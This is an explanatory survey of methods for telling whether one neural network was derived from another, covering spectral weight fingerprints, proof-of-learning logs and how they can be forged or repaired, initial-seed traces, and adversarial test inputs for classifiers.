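Their method, GhostSpec, combines this property with the idea behind HuRef. It computes the singular values of QKᵀ and VO in every layer. C cancels inside each product, and reordering the embedding entries turns QKᵀ into PᵀQKᵀP, which has the same singular values. GhostSpec therefore doesn't need the token embeddings that HuRef uses.

The comparison has four steps:

1. Compute each spectrum's effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Four equal singular values give a rank of 4, and one dominant value gives a rank near 1.
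2. Keep the r largest singular values of each model, where r is the smaller of the two effective ranks, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant then has no effect.
3. Take the mean squared difference between the two lists, (1/r) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)², and average it over the two products.
4. Pair up the layers of the two models in order, with a penalty for skipping layers, and average the differences along the best pairing. This is the distance d.

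The similarity score is 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−k(d − τ))), where τ is a cut-off chosen from data and k sets how sharply the score falls around it. The disguised copies of Llama-2-7b that had scored 0.39 and 0.60 on plain cosine similarity both scored 0.976 with this formula. Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a heavily pruned descendant whose smaller matrices can't be compared position by position, scored 0.889.

On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec's best F1 score (a combined measure of missed detections and false positives, where 1 is perfect) was 0.987. But Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise this score on the same 55 pairs, so it would probably be lower on new pairs. OPT-6.7b, an independent model, scored 0.50 against Llama-2-7b, the score the formula gives when d equals τ. In *SELF*, Zhang and Zheng (2025) propose a related fingerprint that uses eigenvalues as well as singular values.

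Two papers from 2026 take spectra in other directions. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) want to detect degrees of kinship as well as derivation. They distinguish independent models, models of one series in different sizes, and models with a shared base. For each matrix, their Trace score starts from

t(W) = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

For each kind of matrix, the values of t across the layers form a curve. The score for two models is the correlation between their curves, averaged over seven kinds of attention and feed-forward matrix. On more than 110 pairs of models, Trace separated the three groups more clearly than HuRef, AWM or the standard-deviation curves did.

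Trace measures almost the same thing as the standard-deviation curves. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared entries, so when the entries average close to zero, t is approximately their standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the matrix. Such a constant does not affect a correlation. Trace's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from the three feed-forward matrices it adds. Trace also has the same weakness, because a copier can change its curve by rescaling Q and K in opposite directions in a single layer.

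Two models in the same series can score high on Trace even if neither was derived from the other. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, come from the same developer and a similar process, but neither started from the other's weights. Such pairs score higher than models from different developers, and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models fall between the two groups, with an average of 0.479. Trace therefore partly measures the training recipe, and a moderately high score is not enough to show that two models share weights.

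For models with a shared base, Chen, Shang and Liu add subspace alignment, which compares directions in place of sizes. They take the 256 leading columns of L from each model and compute

D = L_sourceᵀ × L_suspect

The singular values of D are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, from 1 for a shared direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. Subspace alignment averages the three smallest values in each layer, and then the three worst layers for each kind of matrix. It was 0.976 for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 10 per cent of Alpaca, a small instruction dataset, 0.889 with the whole dataset, and 0.814 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Trace gave at least 0.997 every time. Subspace alignment thus measures how much a derived model has changed. It would be a poor test of derivation, because Qwen3-4B and its official instruction-tuned version scored only 0.208. It also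 doesn't tolerate reordered rows, because reordering them reorders the entries of every column of L.

The other paper is *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind LoRA-Hash. They use the gate matrix, which many recent models have in the feed-forward part to control how much of each hidden unit's value passes through. They compute an effective rank from its largest singular values, with the same formula as GhostSpec. They then divide the layers into eight groups by depth and average the effective ranks within each group, so the fingerprint is eight numbers. The similarity score is the squared correlation between two fingerprints. The score is robust to reordering, rotation and uniform rescaling, since none of these changes the relative sizes of the singular values.

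In a first set of 29 pairs, 14 of them unrelated, every derived model scored at least 0.91 and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. He and colleagues then tested 120 pairs with a threshold of 0.9, keeping the 64 largest singular values of each matrix. They detected 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. Eight numbers that vary smoothly with depth can evidently match by coincidence, and the first set had too few unrelated pairs to reveal this.

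### Undoing the reordering first

AWM instead works out what the copier changed and corrects for it. Both models have an embedding for each token in their shared vocabulary. AWM compares every embedding dimension of the source with every dimension of the suspect and finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. This recovers the reordering of the dimensions and any sign flips, which AWM then applies to the source's Q and K.

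Rotations would be harder to reverse because they have too many unknowns. AWM therefore compares the realigned matrices with a measure that rotations don't affect, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For matrices A and B whose columns have mean zero, its basic form is

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. AWM uses a version that corrects for bias in small samples. The whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

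Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested AWM and several earlier methods on 60 derived and 90 independent model pairs, and reported how many derived models each method detected with false positives limited to 1 per cent. The table below lists those results with the reparameterisations each method tolerates.

| Method | Reordered units and embeddings | Rotated Q and K | Q and K rescaled oppositely in one layer | Derived models detected |
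|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | No | No | No | 43% |
| Standard-deviation curves | Yes | Nearly | No | 75% |
| HuRef | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87% |
| AWM | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| GhostSpec | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Trace | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Gate spectrum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

One per cent of 90 pairs is less than one pair, so each threshold had to be above the score of every independent pair, and a single odd pair could ruin a method's result. That may explain why plain cosine detected only half of the ordinary fine-tunes here, although it had scored such models above 0.99 in the HuRef experiment. AWM left a wider gap between independent and derived pairs, scoring independent pairs at 1.5 per cent or less and most ordinary fine-tunes above 99. Much of the difference between AWM's and HuRef's results came from models given very long further training.

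None of these scores is a p-value. Zhu and colleagues obtain one from the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary, which is also why plain cosine similarity fails.

### From a sample of weights to a verdict

Earlier research found that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main public library, list no parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite this figure in *modelDNA* as a reason for building a public tool. Given the name of a model, modelDNA compares that model with a database of 37 well-known base models and returns a verdict. It uses established signals, and its contribution is a complete procedure that runs on a laptop.

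modelDNA first downloads only part of the model file. A 7B model takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, but the file starts with an index of where each matrix is stored, and Hugging Face lets users download selected parts of a file. From each matrix, modelDNA takes 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, or about half a million weights. It calculates the blocks' positions from the matrix's role and layer, so it samples the same places in any two models whose matrices have the same shape. The download is 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes.

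From this sample the tool computes four signals:

- the correlation between standard-deviation curves
- the similarity of the normalisation gains and biases, which are small enough to read in full
- the cosine between the sampled weights, an estimate of the full weight cosine
- the correlation between the 32 largest singular values of matrices in selected layers

The last signal is meant to catch disguised copies, but it is weaker than GhostSpec. It uses single matrices, so a change such as doubling one part of Q and halving the matching part of K can affect it. In its fast mode, the tool also estimates the singular values from a band of 192 rows, and reordering the rows would change which ones fall in that band.

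A logistic model then combines the four signals, f₁ to f₄, into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the coefficients on artificial pairs of models and required w₁ to w₄ to be non-negative, so greater similarity can never lower p. If the tool can't compute a signal, it uses that signal's average across unrelated pairs instead. This substitution, which they describe as neutral, pulls the result towards "unrelated". That bias is sensible for a tool whose worst error is a false accusation.

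At p ≥ 0.90 the tool reports a relationship and classifies it as an exact copy, a quantised copy, a fine-tune, a more heavily trained descendant or a likely merge. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains and reports "same family, unresolved". Its other verdicts are "no match" and "insufficient" evidence. It also reports a tie when two closely related base models fit almost equally well, which can happen with Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3.

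Bin Adil and Aamir call p a calibrated probability but advise against taking its exact value literally, because they have too few real models to check it.

The tool's benchmark, LineageBench, has 15 real models whose developers documented their parents. Thirteen count towards the score, and the tool compared each with eight candidate parents. It gave the right parent a p above 0.90 in all 13 cases, the lowest being 0.943 for Google's gemma-2b-it. The 107 "hard negatives" paired models with bases from other families, or one base with another. The highest p among them was 0.660, so there were no false positives.

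Still, the benchmark is small. If the 107 comparisons were independent, a tool with a false positive rate as high as 2.8 per cent would still make no errors one time in twenty. They aren't fully independent, because the same few models recur, so the uncertainty is greater. Similarly, a tool that misses one derived model in five could still detect 13 out of 13. The unrelated pairs also come from different model families, and the results for Trace suggest that separately trained models from the same series would be a harder test.

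The two models left out of the score show other limits of the tool. SOLAR-10.7B was made by deepening a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool can't compare models of different depths, and it returned "no match" with a note about the layers. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as the expected abstention, but a user who reads only the verdict would mistake a derived model for an independent one. The other model was a quantised copy in a packed format that the tool can't fully read. The tool abstained, though it ranked the right parent first.

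### Reading the recipe of a merge

The sampled weights also allow modelDNA to estimate the proportions of a merge. Most merging methods compute each weight of the new model as a weighted average of the parents' weights, or nearly so. Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, the merge's sample y is the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

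The parents are usually fine-tunes of one base, so their samples are almost identical, and fitting the shares directly would mostly fit noise. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 solves this, because the tool can subtract one parent from everything and work with the differences. For two parents the solution is

α₁ = (y − x₂)·(x₁ − x₂) / |x₁ − x₂|²

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose the first parent has the weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.31, the second has 0.48, −0.16 and 0.30, and the merge has 0.494, −0.188 and 0.307. The parents differ by 0.02, −0.04 and 0.01, and the merge differs from the second parent by 0.014, −0.028 and 0.007. The formula gives 0.00147 / 0.0021 = 0.7, so the merge is 70 per cent the first parent and 30 per cent the second.

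To detect a merge, the tool measures how much of the misfit left by the best single parent disappears when it allows a mixture. A good fit alone isn't enough evidence, because almost any mixture of such similar parents fits well. An exact merge scores near 1, while a fine-tune of one parent scores about 0.25, because adding a second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. The tool reports a merge only when the score is at least 0.30.

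NeuralPipe-7B is a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, and its creator published the recipe. In the attention matrices, one parent's share starts at 0 in the first layer, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and reaches 1 in the last. In the feed-forward matrices, it runs the opposite way, from 1 to 0. Using a single pair of shares for the whole model, the tool's fit removed 78 per cent of the misfit, well above the threshold. Bin Adil and Aamir then fitted each layer separately. For the attention matrices, the recovered shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones and differed from them by at most 0.048. For the feed-forward matrices, the correlation was 0.970, and the only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents are so similar that no share fits better than another.

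Monarch-7B was harder to classify. Its creator had combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, using a method that randomly drops part of each parent's changes. The tool estimated the proportions as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, which was nearly right. But the mixture removed only 22 per cent of the misfit, less than a model that isn't a merge can reach by chance, so the tool's verdict was "ambiguous".

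The user also has to supply the candidate parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, one of them received 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry rather than anything AlphaMonarch-7B's developer mixed in.

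## Checking the training record

Comparing weights shows how similar two finished models are, but a developer accused of copying may want to present a record of how the model got its weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for this. The trainer keeps a log during training, and a verifier, such as a court's expert, later repeats parts of the training to check the log.

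### The log and the check

Each training step uses a small batch of examples, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch. To create the record, the trainer does three extra things:

1. At every step, log which examples are in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights.
2. Every k steps, save the weights. A saved set of weights is a checkpoint.
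3. Encrypt the log so that only the verifier can read it, then sign and publish it. The publication date may later help to settle who had the model first.

The verifier then works through the log:

1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims a random start, a statistical test compares each layer with the distribution that its weights supposedly came from. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
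2. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and select the Q largest changes in each epoch.
3. For each selected change, load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the k steps with the logged batches and settings.
4. Compare the recomputed weights W′ with the logged weights W. The change passes if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance. A single failure is enough to reject the record.

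The distance d is typically the ordinary Euclidean one, √(Σ (W′ᵢ − Wᵢ)²).

Checking that the starting weights look random stops someone from training a stolen model a little further, logging those steps honestly and claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Weights soon stop looking random during training. When Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the test detected the change after seven steps on average, when the network was barely better than guessing.

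The verifier selects the largest changes because ordinary training changes the weights only slightly at each step. A forger might join a short genuine log from a random start to another genuine log that begins at the stolen weights. Every step in the combined log would be valid except the jump between the two parts. Jia and colleagues found that this jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models. A verifier who checked the largest change in each epoch would always find the jump, while one who checked the same number of random steps would find it only about once in 390 attempts.

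Suppose a model has three weights, and separately trained versions of it typically end up 0.9 apart. The verifier sets the tolerance at 0.8 per cent of that distance, or 0.0072, and repeats two logged changes.

| | Logged change in the weights | Recomputed change | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine entry | −0.030, 0.040, 0.020 | −0.029, 0.039, 0.020 | 0.0014 | Pass |
| Invented entry | −0.030, 0.040, 0.020 | 0.020, −0.030, −0.010 | 0.0911 | Fail |

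In the second row, the logged batch and settings would have moved the weights in nearly the opposite direction to the logged change, so they can't have produced it.

### Storage, computing and data

The storage and computation required depend mainly on k. A run of E epochs with S steps each produces E × S / k checkpoints, and the verifier repeats E × Q × k steps. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 epochs of 390 steps. The network has about 270,000 weights, so a checkpoint takes up roughly one megabyte. The table shows the storage and computation needed to check one change per epoch (Q = 1).

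| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Share of training repeated | Share of training data revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
| 12 | 7 GB | 3% | 99.8% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 0.2 GB | 100% | 100% |

Many developers already save their weights once per epoch, so the setting in the last row needs no extra storage, but the verifier then has to repeat the entire run. A thousand checkpoints of a 7B language model would take up about 15 terabytes.

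The last column gives the expected share of the data that the verifier needs to see, which is 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E. Even a check that repeats 3 per cent of the training uses nearly every example at some point, because each epoch uses the whole dataset in a new order. This is a serious obstacle for a company whose data is confidential.

### Why the tolerance can't be zero

Repeating a training step on the same data with the same settings doesn't give exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it adds the numbers can vary between runs, software versions and types of chip.

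These tiny differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured them as a fraction of the distance between two separately trained models. For ResNet-20, the difference was 0.001 after they repeated a single step, but 0.955 after they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the difference only to 0.569, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

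The tolerance therefore has to exceed the largest error that can arise from repeating the training honestly, while staying well below the distance between unrelated models. It also has to be higher when the verifier makes more checks, because each check is another chance for an honest trainer to fail. If a genuine change passes 99.9 per cent of the time and the verifier checks 200 changes, an honest trainer passes all 200 checks only about 82 per cent of the time.

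### Faked records

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. A year later, the same seven researchers and a new lead author, Fang, showed that it could take almost none. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses.

One weakness is the fixed tolerance. Suppose the forger of the three-weight model logs a change of 0.001, −0.001, 0.001, and the verifier recomputes it as −0.001, 0.001, −0.001. The two changes point in opposite directions, but they are only 0.0035 apart, so the entry passes. A record made entirely of such small changes can lead from a random start to someone else's finished model without any training. In the experiments, such records passed even when the verifier checked every entry. An earlier attack by another team exploited the same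 weakness, but Fang and colleagues found that it worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, both of which the verifier can refuse.

The other weakness is the rule for choosing changes to check. A forger who knows the rule can include a few genuine large changes and hide the false ones among the small changes, which the verifier ignores. With Q = 5, this misled the verifier every time. Checking random entries as well would help, but nobody knows how to choose a subset whose validity guarantees that the rest is valid.

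Fang and colleagues also propose a repair for the tolerance. If g is the logged change and g′ the recomputed one, the verifier can replace the fixed tolerance with

δ = min(|g|, |g′|)

where |g| is the length of g. A small change now gets a small tolerance. In the example above, both changes have length 0.0017, less than the 0.0035 between them, so the entry fails. The genuine entry in the table still passes easily. Under this rule, the logged and recomputed changes can differ in direction by at most 60 degrees. It stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones.

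It is harder to tell whether somebody who has the final weights could find another valid training path to them with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues found no practical way to do this, but they could not rule it out, because that depends on unsolved problems about how networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists attack-resistant proof-of-learning as unsolved.

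### Attempts at repair

One approach replaces the tolerance with an exact test. The trainer publishes a hash of each checkpoint, and the verifier's recomputed weights must have the same hash. But *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that rounding differences change the hash, so an honest trainer can fail the test.

Zero-knowledge proofs could show that every training step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Deng and colleagues report that proving one step takes about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run as long as the ResNet-20 runs (78,000 steps) would take more than two years.

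In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud broadened the goal to proving which data produced a model. In one of their methods, the trainer commits to a random seed before training. A random number generator turns this seed into the initial weights, so the trainer can't search afterwards for initial weights that make a false training record pass the check.

PoLO, the system that Deng and colleagues propose, avoids repeating the training at all. It divides training into stages and adds a different watermark at each one. Before stage x, the trainer computes

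H = hash(weights after stage x − 1, x, secret number from the verifier, trainer's identity)

This hash determines the watermark's bits, their positions among the weights and the key for reading them. Training continues until enough of the bits are readable. To check the stage, the verifier asks for the checkpoints from before and after it, tests the later one's accuracy, computes H from the earlier one and reads the watermark from the later one. The verifier hashes the trainer's own file instead of recreating it, so rounding doesn't affect the hash and the training data isn't needed.

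Deng and colleagues report that checking this way takes 1.5 to 10 per cent of the resources that earlier methods need, and that forging a chain takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one. At the low end, forging takes only 10 per cent more. The analysis also assumes that forgers want to sell in a marketplace that refuses models without a valid watermark, so it does not cover someone who runs a stolen model as a private service and has no need to forge anything.

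PoLO also verifies less than the original procedure. A readable watermark shows that the trainer knew the previous checkpoint, but not that training on particular data produced the next one. Like other watermarks, PoLO can't help with models that already exist.

### When the suspect has no record

An honest developer may be unable to reproduce a model's training path. They may have deleted the checkpoints to save space, lost the order of the batches, trained on data that a contract forbids them to share, or moved to hardware that gives different results. Before 2021 developers had no standard checking procedure to prepare for, and most have had no reason to keep a complete log. Surveys of fingerprinting sometimes infer that a developer who can't reproduce the training path must have derived the model from somebody else's, but this inference is too strong.

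A developer's failure to produce a valid training record is stronger evidence of derivation when honest developers rarely fail to produce one. Suppose one in ten suspect models is derived, and 95 per cent of the developers of derived models and 40 per cent of the developers of independent models can't produce a valid record. Among 1,000 suspect models, 95 derived models and 360 independent ones would lack a valid record, so lacking one raises the probability of derivation from 10 per cent to about 21 per cent. If every developer kept such records and only 2 per cent of honest developers failed to produce a valid one, the probability would rise to 84 per cent.

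A failed check also doesn't identify where the weights came from. A developer who can't document a model's training may have taken the weights from Llama or Qwen, or may not have taken them from anyone. The developer can't offer a documented independent run as an innocent explanation, but the owner still needs evidence that connects the suspect to a particular model.

A valid record is more informative because it traces the weights back to a random start. But it doesn't rule out distillation, since an accurate log of a distilled model's training will pass the check. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't link a model to a substitute distilled from it, although a verifier who sees the training data may recognise where the data came from.

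### Traces of the random start

Even without a log, the finished model may retain some evidence of how it began. In *SeedPrints* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues ran 10,000 random token sequences through an untrained language model. Roughly 20 per cent of the vocabulary accounted for the top choice on 80 per cent of the inputs, whereas an unbiased model would have favoured all next tokens about equally. The favoured tokens depended on the random seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes such preferences to the structure of transformers.

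Training covers up most of this pattern but doesn't quite erase it. The average correlation between an initial model's preferences and those of its trained descendant was only about 0.006, yet it stayed above the level for unrelated models. With thousands of inputs, such a weak signal can be enough. Tong and colleagues test for it as follows:

1. Generate random input vectors and run the same ones through both models.
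2. For each model, average every output over all the inputs and list the outputs with the lowest averages. These change less in training than the highest ones.
3. Keep the outputs that are on both lists, and convert their values for each input into relative probabilities.
4. For each of these outputs, compute Kendall's rank correlation between the models. It measures how often they agree on which of two inputs gives the output a higher probability.
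5. Test whether these correlations exceed those from random noise. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a shared lineage.

SeedPrints is a dynamic fingerprint, even though its target is the initial weights.

Four models trained from different seeds each matched their own initial versions, with p-values between 0.007 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Comparisons between different seeds gave p-values from 0.21 to 0.68. HuRef and the standard-deviation curves couldn't reliably tell these cases apart early in training. The 2026 version of *SeedPrints* argues that most earlier evaluations were too easy because they tested fine-tuned copies of fully trained models. On 696 pairs from Shao and colleagues' benchmark, SeedPrints did about as well as the best earlier method.

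The p-values should be treated with caution because the test counts the correlations for different outputs as separate observations, although they all come from the same inputs. It also compares them with artificial noise instead of with real independent models, which may have small similarities. Four comparisons between different seeds are too few to show that the false positive rate is 1 per cent. A copier could also reorder the embedding entries, so that the same input vector represents something different in each model. The examiner would have to undo the reordering before running the test, as AWM does.

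### Searching for the seed

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* went further and tried to recover the seeds themselves. The paper is about hardware rather than copying, but its method is also relevant to lineage. The method is static because it uses only the published weights.

A GPU fills a large matrix with random numbers by dividing the work among many threads. The number of threads can depend on how many processor cores the chip has, so the same seed can produce different matrices on different chips. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the researchers searched for the combination of seed and thread count that best reproduced the traces left in each model's weights. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's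 Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152 cores depending on the version.

A simplified calculation shows how a search like this can detect very faint traces. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. Its correlation with an unrelated random matrix of the same size has a standard deviation of about 1/√16,800,000, or 0.00024. If the finished weights still have a correlation of 0.02 with their initial values, the right seed scores 0.02/0.00024, or about 82 standard deviations, above what chance would produce on average.

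Unemployment Labs tried roughly 6 trillion combinations and estimated that the best match by chance would reach about 8 sigma. This is cautious, because the expected maximum for normally distributed results is a little over 7 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method's results also matched the developers' statements about hardware for all 24 models that allowed a comparison, and the researchers reproduced two of the Blackwell matches on physical chips.

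These matches are therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. They are less conclusive about hardware, because a developer can create the initial weights on one chip and train on another, and the researchers excluded specially configured AMD chips for only one of the six models. The researchers also say that the results don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export law.

### What a shared seed shows

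Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as its Kimi K3, and suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. That is plausible for successive models from one company, but the shared seed doesn't prove it. Separate training runs can start from the same seed, even at different companies. Programmers often use 42 or 123, both of which appear in the SeedPrints experiments. If two developers choose 42 and use the same architecture, software and thread count, their models can start with identical weights even if neither developer has seen the other's model.

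A shared seed can therefore show that two models had the same random start, but one is derived from the other only if it was trained from the other's trained weights. Once the examiner has recovered the initial weights, they can subtract them from both models and compare what remains. A fine-tuned copy should have nearly all the changes that the source learned. Two separate runs from the same start should have much less in common, though probably more than two runs from different starts. The examiner would therefore need reference models that share a seed.

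If an examiner finds a strong trace of a different seed throughout the suspect's weights and no trace of the source's seed, the suspect very probably had its own random start. This is better evidence of independence than a missing training record is of copying, and it doesn't require the developer's cooperation. The examiner has to look for both seeds, because a copier could add a faint pattern from a new seed to stolen weights without removing the original pattern.

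The search also has to cover the whole model, because a trace in one matrix may not hold for the rest. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights come from Moonshot's earlier Hopper generation of models, for example, but a small part matches Blackwell. Finding no seed proves little, because a 64-bit seed has about 18 quintillion possible values, and a search of 6 trillion combinations would almost certainly miss one that a developer had picked at random from the full range.

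## Testing a classifier with chosen inputs

A black-box test needs only the suspect model's answers, whereas comparing weights or checking a training record requires files that the suspect's developer may refuse to hand over. Much of the early research on black-box tests dealt with image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The source model's owner has full access to it and uses that access to choose the test pictures.

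### Where two labels tie

A classifier computes a score for every label, called a logit. With c labels and logits Z₁, …, Z_c, the probability of label i is

gᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Z_c))

and the classifier answers with the label that has the largest logit. The decision boundary, where two labels tie for first place, divides the space of possible pictures into regions with different labels.

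Training determines this boundary only loosely. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the training pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible lists. Many different boundaries therefore classify nearly all the training pictures correctly, and the network's random initial weights affect which one it ends up with. A fine-tuned or pruned copy begins with the source's boundary and usually shifts it only a little. A distilled model learns about that boundary only through the source's answers. Chen and colleagues, who built DeepJudge, found that distilled models became easier to identify as they imitated the source more closely.

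Since most ordinary photographs lie far from the boundary, the examiner usually has to make the test pictures.

### IPGuard

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, gave a simple recipe:

1. Take a picture that the source labels i, and choose a different target label j. Starting from a training picture and choosing the label that the source considers least likely worked best.
2. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce ReLU(Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ − Zᵢ). Here ReLU(s) is the larger of s and 0, max Zₜ is the largest logit among the remaining labels, and k is a number that the owner sets.
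3. Stop when the sum reaches zero, and record the source's label for the finished picture.
4. Repeat until there are 100 pictures, send them all to the suspect and compute the matching rate.

The first term is zero when the logit for j exceeds the logit for i by at least k, and the second is zero when no third label has a higher logit than i. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and frog are 5, 1 and 2, i is cat, the target j is dog, and k is 1. The sum is (5 − 1 + 1) + 0 = 5. If the adjustments change the logits to 3.2, 4.3 and 2, both terms are zero, and the picture is just on the dog side of the boundary between cat and dog.

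The result resembles an adversarial example, an input altered to make a classifier err. Attackers usually want the alteration to be invisible, but an owner doesn't need this, which saves a lot of time. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, IPGuard took about 76 seconds per picture, while a standard attack that looks for the smallest alteration took about 20 minutes.

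Cao and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They derived models by fine-tuning, partly retraining or pruning the originals.

| Dataset | Derived models | Matching rates | Independent models | Matching rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 71–100% | 80 | 0–9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 99–100% | 80 | 0–2% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 90–100% | 10 | 0–1% |

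On each CIFAR dataset, 50 of the independent models had the source's architecture. The 50 such models on CIFAR-10 were about as accurate as the source, at 91 to 92 per cent, but none matched it on more than 9 of the 100 pictures. The ImageNet test was easier because none of its independent models shared the source's architecture. Cao and colleagues did not test distilled models.

Other teams could not reproduce this clear separation. When Chen and colleagues ran IPGuard, it missed four of the five kinds of fine-tuned and pruned copy they made. *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that independent CIFAR-10 models with the source's architecture and training data gave the recorded label for 63 per cent of IPGuard's pictures. (This is not the Xu team behind *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*.) Copies with a new last layer and all layers retrained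 matched on 62 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in Cao and colleagues' test. Xu and colleagues retrained the copies for longer and at higher learning rates, which may explain why the copies matched less. But the independent models also matched much more often than in Cao and colleagues' test, which the retraining can't explain, so the two teams' sources or settings probably differed in some other way as well.

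### Near the boundary or far from it

The number k in IPGuard's formula controls how far past the boundary each picture goes. Choosing k involves a trade-off common to all methods of this kind.

Suppose the source labels a photograph "cat", and the owner alters the photograph in the direction that turns the label to "dog" over the shortest distance. The source switches at a distance of 100. Five derived models switch at 90, 98, 104, 110 and 140, because their boundaries have moved slightly. Five independent models switch at 130, 160, 200, 250 and 400. The independent models tend to switch later because the owner chose the direction that was shortest for the source.

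| Distance of the test picture | Derived models that answer "dog" | Independent models that answer "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 120 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 180 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 300 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A picture barely past the boundary is very specific to the source, but a small change to the model can make it useless. A picture far past the boundary still works after larger changes, but independent classifiers also start to label it a dog. In this example no distance separates all ten models, because one derived model switches later than the first independent one, so examiners use many pictures and look at the matching rate.

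Cao and colleagues observed the same pattern as they raised k. The matching rates of derived models rose faster than those of independent models at first, but more slowly beyond some point. The best k therefore depends on how much the copier changes the model, which the owner doesn't know in advance.

### Looking for shared mistakes

An owner can also search directly for inputs that fool only copies, without relying on distance. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2021) uses the fact that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one classifier also fools others. It calls an example conferrable if it transfers to the source's copies but not to independent models. To find such examples, the owner trains copies and independent models as references, then alters a picture until the source and its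 copies give the same wrong label while the independent models still give the right one.

The extra training takes a lot of computation. It can involve up to 30 models, according to Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. The examples may also transfer to independent models outside the reference set. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, independent models with the source's architecture and training data matched on 56 per cent of the examples.

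Peng and colleagues object that an ordinary adversarial example describes the boundary only in one small region. They use a universal perturbation, a single pattern v that changes the source's answer when added to almost any picture. Formally, v must be no longer than a limit ξ and must satisfy

P(label of x + v ≠ label of x) ≥ 1 − δ

for a picture x drawn at random and a small δ. Such patterns exist because the boundary runs in similar directions around many different pictures. They therefore reflect its overall shape.

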